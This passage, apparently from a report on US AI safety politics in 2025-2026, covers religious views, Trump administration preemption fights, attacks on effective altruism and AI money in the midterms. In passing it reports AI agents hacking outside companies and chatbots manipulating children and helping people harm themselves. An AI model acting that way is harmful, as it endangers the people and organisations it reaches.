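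AI welfare could divide effective altruists and religious constituencies sooner. Some effective altruists think AI systems may already have experiences that matter morally, or may soon have them, and Anthropic employs people to study the question. The 2019 evangelical statement rejected assigning human worth or moral agency to technology. Utah and Idaho, both very religious states, have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. People who think moral concern should extend to every being that can suffer will find it hard to support such laws permanently. A Christian who thinks only human beings bear God's image may find research on AI welfare absurd or even idolatrous.

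The idea that digital minds might replace humanity is even more divisive, though few people in the field defend it. On some utilitarian views, a universe full of happy digital minds would be better than one with a few billion humans, and the fact that humans came first would not matter much. In its request, FLI invites religious groups to respond to people who feel "even excitement" about a successor species. Most safety researchers agree with the churches on this, since they entered the field to stop AI from killing everyone. But unlike a bishop, who objects to any replacement, some of them object mainly to being replaced by the wrong kind of mind.

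### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has used Christian ideas to argue against AI safety. He is a Christian, and years ago he was an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute. In interviews and private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he discussed the Antichrist, a tyrant whom many Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. Thiel thinks such a ruler would gain power today by talking constantly about catastrophe. He cites a biblical verse in which sudden destruction comes while people say "peace and safety".

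The rest of his argument is political. He argues that modern dangers such as nuclear war and runaway AI cross borders, so only a world government could promise to protect everyone from them. Frightened people would accept that government, which would then stop scientific progress and never give up power. In his view, people who warn of AI catastrophe and demand global controls are therefore helping to prepare for this tyranny. According to reports of the lectures, he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the kind of people he meant.

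Thiel can cite some writers in the field in his support. Bostrom has argued that survival might require constant surveillance of everybody, which is close to the regime Thiel fears. MIRI's treaty would also need inspectors with access to data centres in many countries. But international inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades, and this has not led to a world government. Thiel's argument would also count against any warning of a global danger, real or not, so it cannot help anyone decide whether the danger from AI is real.

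Ross Douthat, a Catholic columnist at the New York Times, raised another objection in a 2025 interview with Thiel, saying that a tyrant who wanted to rule the world would find the surveillance and military technology Thiel invests in extremely useful. Thiel replied that he did not think he was building such tools for a tyrant. The objection is stronger for superintelligence. If Aschenbrenner is right that its owner could dominate every other country, a race to build it could lead to a single world ruler faster than a treaty against it would.

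Thiel's reading also puts him at odds with Pope Leo, who wants strong rules for AI. Leo has warned of extremely rich people who invest in AI while "totally ignoring the value of human beings", as quoted by TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford. Evangelicals do not answer to the pope, and some share Thiel's suspicion of global institutions, which may be one reason Moore and Rodriguez asked for an American council and an American victory instead of a treaty. But they also asked for limits on superintelligence, and Thiel's argument does not obviously allow for such limits.

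### Did secularism delay the alliance?

The movement's secularism probably delayed its outreach to religious groups, but by less than the dates suggest. FLI was founded in 2014, and its religious project seems to have begun only in 2024. For most of that time the field hardly tried to reach the public, and its members had little to ask of churches until they began to argue openly for slowing AI. FLI published its first religious guest post fourteen months after its pause letter, and even a devout organisation might have needed some of that time to find staff and contacts.

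The churches' own priorities also contributed, since in 2019 and 2020 they were focused on dignity, bias and work. Most clergy would have found a researcher who talked about superintelligence eccentric, as most academics did. More capable AI changed that for both believers and unbelievers. Populist Republicans moved in the same direction, and in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to have the most powerful models tested before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

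Secularism now does more to limit the alliance's depth. The field has few members whom a denomination would recognise as its own, so it depends on a handful of specialists, many of them at FLI or paid by it. FLI's grants fund groups such as the Institute for Security and Technology, which brings discussions of AI to congregations. In June, FLI's religion team convened a Washington gathering on the encyclical, which *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes. The effort is still small. The $1.5 million FLI offered religious projects is less than 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

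Neglecting religious constituencies hurts a left-leaning field, because churches are among the few places where it could meet large numbers of conservatives. Hostility from religious leaders can't explain the neglect, since Benanti invited the scientists to Rome and the pope shared a stage with Anthropic.

Atheists and Baptists can agree that nobody should build a machine that humans cannot control, and they can keep agreeing as long as that is the danger they face. They are more likely to disagree about whether people should want to overcome death, share the world with digital minds or hand it over to them, and this is a bigger obstacle to closer cooperation than unbelief itself. Those hopes are more common in secular communities, but many atheists do not share them and would have much less to hide from religious leaders.

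## The Trump administration and the right

Most of the people who made Donald Trump's AI policy did not want limits on AI, unlike the ministers who wrote to him in 2025. Several of these policymakers came from the tech right, the Republican-allied investors, founders and officials who oppose most AI regulation. The populist right, the part of the Republican coalition that distrusts large technology companies, has fought the tech right over AI since spring 2025. Neither side paid much attention to effective altruists at first, but by September 2026 the Department of War was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.

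### Vance in Paris

Three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump signed another that effectively ended its safety-testing requirements. Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he warned that excessive rules might kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, though most of the largest AI companies had opposed SB 1047 the year before.

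Vance also promised to put American workers at the centre of AI policy, which is hard to reconcile with removing most of the rules. Hausenloy (2025), an independent AI policy researcher, read the speech as an attempt to satisfy three factions. Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen wanted the government to leave developers alone. National-security hawks wanted to beat China. Populists feared for workers' jobs, and the religious among them thought building "machine gods" might be heresy. Hausenloy judged that accelerationists and the more aggressive hawks had the upper hand, and that effective altruists were "an afterthought".

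### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. With some exceptions, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, including those already passed. It included no federal rules to replace them.

The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

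Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opposition to the moratorium that ranged from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and that legislators would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other governors praised the budget bill but rejected any clause that stopped states from protecting their citizens.

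Many populists were also worried about jobs. That May, Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reported that his warning spread quickly through pro-Trump media. Bannon told his listeners to expect mass unemployment among people under 30. Populists were using Amodei's forecast as one of their best arguments sixteen months before Trump's allies made him their main villain.

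Republicans could have passed the budget bill in the Senate without Democratic votes, but Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled over the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the moratorium from the bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

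That count exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, recalled that around one in the morning everyone realised the moratorium did not have the votes. Cruz himself then voted to remove it. Safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, but Republican rebels decided the outcome. Republicans mostly cited children, jobs and states' rights rather than extinction.

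### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, who he claimed had paid for a $1 billion campaign to frighten Americans (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a moratorium on advanced systems. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and by far the most to Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy.

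Weiss-Blatt's account of the funding is largely right, and she has a point when she calls the network "top down", because one foundation gives more than the other main funders combined. But much of the money paid for technical research rather than persuasion.

Sacks also claimed that the donors manufactured public concern, but showing this requires evidence that their money changed people's minds. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much EA donors spend in each. In the Ipsos survey that appears to be the source of these figures, Canadians and the Dutch were about as wary as Americans, although donors had much less reason to try to influence opinion in those countries.

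Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had manufactured the concern, the public would probably share the donors' particular fears. He added that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it. So much money has probably changed some minds, especially since some of it pays for advocacy and journalism. But a parent could come to distrust chatbots without donors' influence, for example after reading about a teenager's suicide.

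### Preemption after the Senate vote

Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Congress rejected that too, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the administration was turning to executive action. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the resulting order protects innovation from costly and inconsistent state laws. The table shows where the main efforts stood in late November 2026 and draws mostly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

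| Date | Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws; withholds some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years; requires audits of frontier developers twice a year | Not law |
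| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposed |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new state duties for AI developers in three areas | A sponsor wants to protect stronger state laws |

The privacy group EPIC has opposed the administration's moves. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal them, but the threat of a lawsuit can influence legislators. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The suits may not have been the reason, since Colorado had already amended the act once. Platformer reports that Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their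 AI bills.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-wrote the June draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

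Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. A bill like this could divide the coalition that defeated the moratorium, because it would spare the laws populists care about most and restrict the ones the AI safety field worked for.

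On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version is more likely to pass than it would have been a year earlier. If it passed, courts would probably have to decide whether a state law is more protective when, for example, it requires faster incident reports but fewer audits.

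### A new model changes some minds

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 companies early access to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more. Officials also began discussing a formal review of powerful new models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden's administration pursued it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

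The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to do the testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given Biden's AI Safety Institute that name in June 2025, while complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security". Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the administration's earlier contempt had turned into something like mild panic. He also reported critics' worry that officials could use reviews to block models they considered "woke".

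In June the federal government went further than any state in regulating AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of two of its models, Mythos and Fable. The controls effectively created a licensing system that could later cover other developers, whereas SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The takedown was temporary, and a newer version of Fable is now publicly available. Trump also signed an order that month on AI innovation and cybersecurity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

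Two of the officials most sceptical of regulation had lost influence by then. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reported in March that Sacks would remain AI czar, but he had given up the job by early May. His deputy Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, planned to leave by the end of June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos might do to banks and persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take the danger seriously. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing Sacks's work on preemption.

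The capabilities of one model influenced these officials more than years of advocacy had, although they worried mostly about hacking rather than a loss of human control over AI. They had not become friendlier to EA, and were defending their blacklisting of Anthropic in court at the time.

### Humans First and the populists

Some safety groups had meanwhile begun working with populists. The best known is Humans First, which grew out of a project of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a meeting in a New York church hall in March, where Bannon's colleague Joe Allen joined Jeremy Ornstein, an activist from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under a new leader, Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise Trump's rally near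 the White House on 6 January 2021. She said the left and right worked too differently to share one organisation.

Humans First was behind the May letter in which Bannon and other Trump allies called for the most powerful models to need government approval before release. In an article, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called the group a repackaged regulatory programme. Sacks shared the article and dismissed Humans First as a "censorship power play" by effective altruists.

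The claim about its origins is true, and the project's early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given nothing to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined and had taken none of his money. "I don't know who he is," she said, adding that she had got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people commit crimes or kill themselves.

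The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" agenda, said that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired a few Republican lobbyists as cover for a movement whose staff, donors and goals remained overwhelmingly Democratic. The $5.9 billion includes left-of-centre political causes and other grants, so it does not measure spending on AI. The description of the staff is fair, since every survey finds very few conservatives. But the hiring does not show that the lobbyists are cover, because a movement with few conservatives would also hire Republicans if it sincerely wanted to hear from them.

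Humans First started with EA money but seems to have developed its own agenda. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the platform the group released in October. Many effective altruists would support the export controls, but few would have thought of the visa restrictions, and rationalists have long favoured open immigration. Populists had already quarrelled with Sacks and Musk over visas for technology workers. The platform suggests that conservatives now run Humans First, although the Center for AI Safety would welcome its main request to Trump.

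Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who had complained about EA's political skew, is a member of Humans First. He answered Sacks as both an effective altruist and a conservative, saying that Sacks had misrepresented the campaign and that effective altruists should fight back harder when senior officials smear them. One reply to Miller advised relying on fair-minded outsiders such as Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047. Miller's membership complicates the claim that effective altruists must be deceiving the right, because he belongs to both groups, but Sacks can also cite it as another link between Humans First and EA.

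The Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead maintained a coalition of left and right. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists the speakers for FLI's "Pro-Human Assembly" on 15 September, including Bannon, Sanders, Blackburn, the head of a teachers' union and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Bannon accused "the Oligarchs" of having lied from the beginning about the dangers of AI. FLI could bring these people together because its declaration asked for things they all wanted, such as holding companies accountable and preventing concentration of power.

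### The attacks of September 2026

Before the assembly, Trump had attacked people who warned about AI. Coxon's resignation had attracted wide attention, AI agents had hacked outside companies, and several AI leaders had endorsed slowing down. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared fears of AI to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported that he also ruled out any slowdown.

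Other officials attacked EA by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quoted Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed that a memo against EA was circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there.

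| Claim | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: fear of AI is a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", which Democrats are stoking | Many Democrats do want AI rules | Bannon and Blackburn share the fear, and so do the heads of several AI companies |
| Sacks and his podcast co-hosts: the alarm is a "psyop" tied to the election | It peaked two months before the midterms | The hacking incidents were real |
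| Sacks: someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation | Coxon reportedly had help from an EA network when he went public | Leaving cost him his unvested equity |
| Memo: EA "built the AI-doom pipeline", and Amodei helped to build EA | EA recruited and funded much of the field; Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, which his sister's husband led | Two Oxford philosophers founded EA, and Amodei says he is not a member |
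| Memo: EA puts "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families" | Effective altruists fund charities abroad, and some work on shrimp welfare | They count foreigners equally with citizens, not above them |

Hallas (2026) reported the claim about Coxon in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Sacks also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This position is more defensible than Trump's, because people can panic about a real danger. It also leaves safety to the companies whose leaders were asking for rules.

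The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, though a single poll cannot show a trend.

Trump's administration also kept some of the institutions for managing that risk. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The Commerce Department's testing centre continued under its third name in 18 months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are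 reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### Politics, investors or Anthropic

The recruits' politics explain some of the hostility to them but little of the opposition to AI rules. EA leaned just as far left in early 2025, but it was an afterthought when Vance dismissed safety worries and House Republicans wrote the moratorium. Sacks also attacked Humans First, which wanted regulation, even after it had become a conservative group led by a Trump loyalist.

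The profile mattered more in deciding whom to attack and how. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace, but the memo singled out Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety, and that people around the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird". A more conservative movement would probably have got more meetings and given the memo's author less material.

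Amodei also stood out because Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Pete Hegseth was plainly referring to this dispute when he complained, in a remark Forlini quotes, that "sanctimonious rhetoric" about EA had served to "strong arm" the military. The dispute explains much of the anger at Anthropic in 2026, but not Sacks's campaign, which began in 2025, before the dispute became public.

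Investors' financial interests fit the longer record better. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog hostile to Sacks, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered policy to the industry's benefit. Andreessen gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign. In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, Bannon called the White House technology office "captive" to such men. One of the harshest attacks on EA that Curi and Caputo quote came from a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company.

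Sacks and Andreessen may sincerely believe that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China, and none of this proves otherwise. Trump also had his own reasons to oppose a slowdown. According to Basu, he sees the AI boom, with its data centres and rising share prices, as his achievement, and calls for a slowdown as an attempt to take it from him. He would probably have resented those calls whoever made them, but effective altruists' concern for causes such as shrimp welfare made it easier to turn his supporters against them.

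## The 2026 midterm elections: backing candidates in both parties

In autumn 2026, Trump's allies portrayed AI safety as the project of a strange left-wing movement, while the field's main election network was running ads for both Republicans and Democrats. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November. Most of the Democrats the network supported won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost.

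### Who paid for the committees

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spend on AI politics. The PAC has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Each arm got $10 million from it in the second quarter, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By the summer, the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats, but nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology critic Molly White.

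Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy. The Republican arm is called Defending Our Values. Transformer's tracker of AI money in federal elections lists two gifts from Anthropic, totaling $40 million, to Public First Action, an allied nonprofit. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. That condition may not have covered both gifts, and a nonprofit that receives money for lobbying can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money directly to the super PAC.

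Two newer groups are more populist. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and teachers' and professors' unions. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Both groups care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. They want to make it embarrassing for any politician to take the industry's money. They also want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI companies, while Public First wants both parties to take up the issue.

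Gage, using Transformer's tracker, reports that tech-right groups had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, and safety and populist groups $44.4 million. The side that wanted regulation spent about 60% more, though Leading the Future still had over $20 million in the bank. These totals are provisional because the committees did not have to file their post-election reports until 3 December. White's separate tracker puts total spending by AI super PACs slightly higher, at $79 million.

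### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

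Unlike Carrick Flynn in 2022, Bores had held office and had a record on the subject his donors cared about. But he also relied heavily on donors from outside his state. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported early in the race that three quarters of his campaign donations came from other states, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates. Rivals accused him of being beholden to billionaires. The attacks on him attracted more outside money, including nearly $2 million from a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

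Neither network got much for its money. Public First lost its largest bet, and Leading the Future beat a candidate who wanted AI rules, but the nomination went to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the 35 elections in which AI groups had spent money by late June. The industry may still have discouraged state legislators from writing AI bills, since they now know that a bill could bring $8 million in attack ads, though it could also bring $15 million in support.

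### The November results

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, reported winning 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. The table covers the general-election races that Gage lists for the four groups, excluding safe seats.

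| Race | Candidate | AI groups involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 11 | Scott Wiener (D) | Public First for | Won |
| Colorado 8 | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First for | Won |
| Ohio 7 | Brian Poindexter (D) | Public First for | Won |
| Pennsylvania 7 | Bob Brooks (D) | Public First for | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First for | Won |
| Texas 35 | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First for | Lost |
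| Texas 9 | Alex Mealer (R) | Public First for | Lost |
| Alabama 2 | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First for | Lost |
| Florida 25 | Scott Singer (R) | Public First for; Leading the Future for his opponent | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future for | Lost |
| Montana 1 | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future for; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future for; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
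| Ohio Senate | Jon Husted (R) | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against | Lost |
| Arizona 1 | Jay Feely (R) | Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| California 34 | Jimmy Gomez (D) | Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| Kansas Senate and four House seats | Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan (all R) | Tomorrow Together against | All lost |

Wiener, who introduced SB 1047 and SB 53, will now be able to write federal bills. His win did not depend on the national swing, because San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any year. Leading the Future's worst loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to federal records available by 6 November. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly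 not working.

The populists' apparently perfect record of 11 defeats for 11 targets counts Husted twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they also flipped at least seven Senate seats and won in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

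Comparing two predictions for each of the 20 races helps separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. The first is that Democrats win and Republicans lose. The second is that the candidate preferred by safety or populist groups wins or, where only Leading the Future took part, that its candidate loses. The first is right in 18 races and the second in 16. The two agree in 14 races, so those results can't show whether the money had any effect.

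Party and AI money predicted different winners in only six races. In five of them, Public First supported a Republican, and four of those Republicans lost. The fifth, Ricketts, won against an independent rather than a Democrat, and the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against that opponent. In the sixth race, Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez, a Democrat, and he lost. Party therefore predicted four of the six results, and AI money predicted two. The clearest case is Florida's 25th district, where a Democrat backed by the AI industry beat a Republican backed by the safety network.

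Six races are too few to show that the money had no effect. It could have moved several races by a point or two without changing who won. A better test would be to compare the Republicans these groups attacked with similar Republicans they left alone, and check whether those attacked lost more votes.

### What voters wanted

Voters took a much clearer position on data centres than on candidates backed by AI companies. They sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centres.

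Polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI drove the vote of only 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The results are compatible if Cygnal asked people to choose one main issue, because voters can consider AI a major factor without ranking it first. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

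These totals cover all voters, so they cannot show how far apart Republicans and Democrats are. The evidence on politicians is better. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

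Republican voters probably don't share their representatives' enthusiasm. Measures against data centres passed in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio alone, which would be unlikely if only Democrats disliked data centres. The 2024 poll that found strong support for SB 1047 among Californians of both parties suggests that Republican voters also favour safety rules, but it covered one state and is two years old.

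Disliking data centres is also different from fearing that AI will cause human extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and that they were not angry about any one thing AI had done. A legislator could respond to that feeling with cheaper electricity or help for laid-off workers, without regulating frontier models.

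### Where staff sent their own money

Donation records offer a check on surveys of political views, because giving a candidate $3,500 takes more commitment than answering a survey question. Individuals may give a candidate up to that amount for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported more than $880,000 in donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. The article suggested that EA's influence might partly explain the unusual scale.

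By October, Transformer's tracker listed about $780,000 in donations from Anthropic staff to seven candidates for Congress, all Democrats. Bores received $263,000, Wiener $202,000 and Rutinel $192,000. Staff at Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, which funds Transformer, also gave to Bores or Wiener.

The tracker follows only selected recipients, including some Republicans, so a gift to an ordinary Republican might not appear. Its list for Google shows $18,500 for Ricketts, nearly all from executives, while the company's researchers gave to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. Its list for Anthropic shows nothing for Ricketts, although Public First supported him.

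These records are consistent with the surveys, which found very few conservatives, but they support the surveys less than they appear to. Donors were choosing candidates for their positions on AI, and the legislators best known for writing AI safety laws were Democrats, so a Republican who feared AI might well have given to Wiener. There are also too few donors to check the surveys closely. If conservatives were as rare among Anthropic's 70 donors as among the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, only two of the donors would be conservatives.

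Anthropic staff gave $105,000 to Public First's Republican arm and $100,000 to its Democratic one. All but $5,000 of this came from Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher who gave $100,000 to each. His gifts are good evidence of a strategy of working with both parties, but they are no evidence that his colleagues are conservative.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, is a clearer exception. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he gave $250,000 to a Republican Senate super PAC and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans, and the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to win over the Trump administration. He may have become a Republican or may have been helping his company.

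### What members of Congress say about AI

The LessWrong post *What Washington Says About AGI* looks for a partisan split among members of Congress. Its author had Claude search the web for every member's public statements on AI, then had GPT-4o use them to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China dominated their views. The author plotted these scores against ratings of each member's ideology, leaving out 151 members for whom Claude found nothing substantial.

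Taking AGI seriously had no obvious connection with party. The post names 21 members who do: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. But going by the post's descriptions, Sanders and nine of the ten Democrats show at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans, one of whom the post marks only as "maybe". Most of the other Republicans worry only about losing a race with China. One of them is Ricketts, so the only winning Republican on Public First's list above seems to have been worried about China rather than about losing control of AI.

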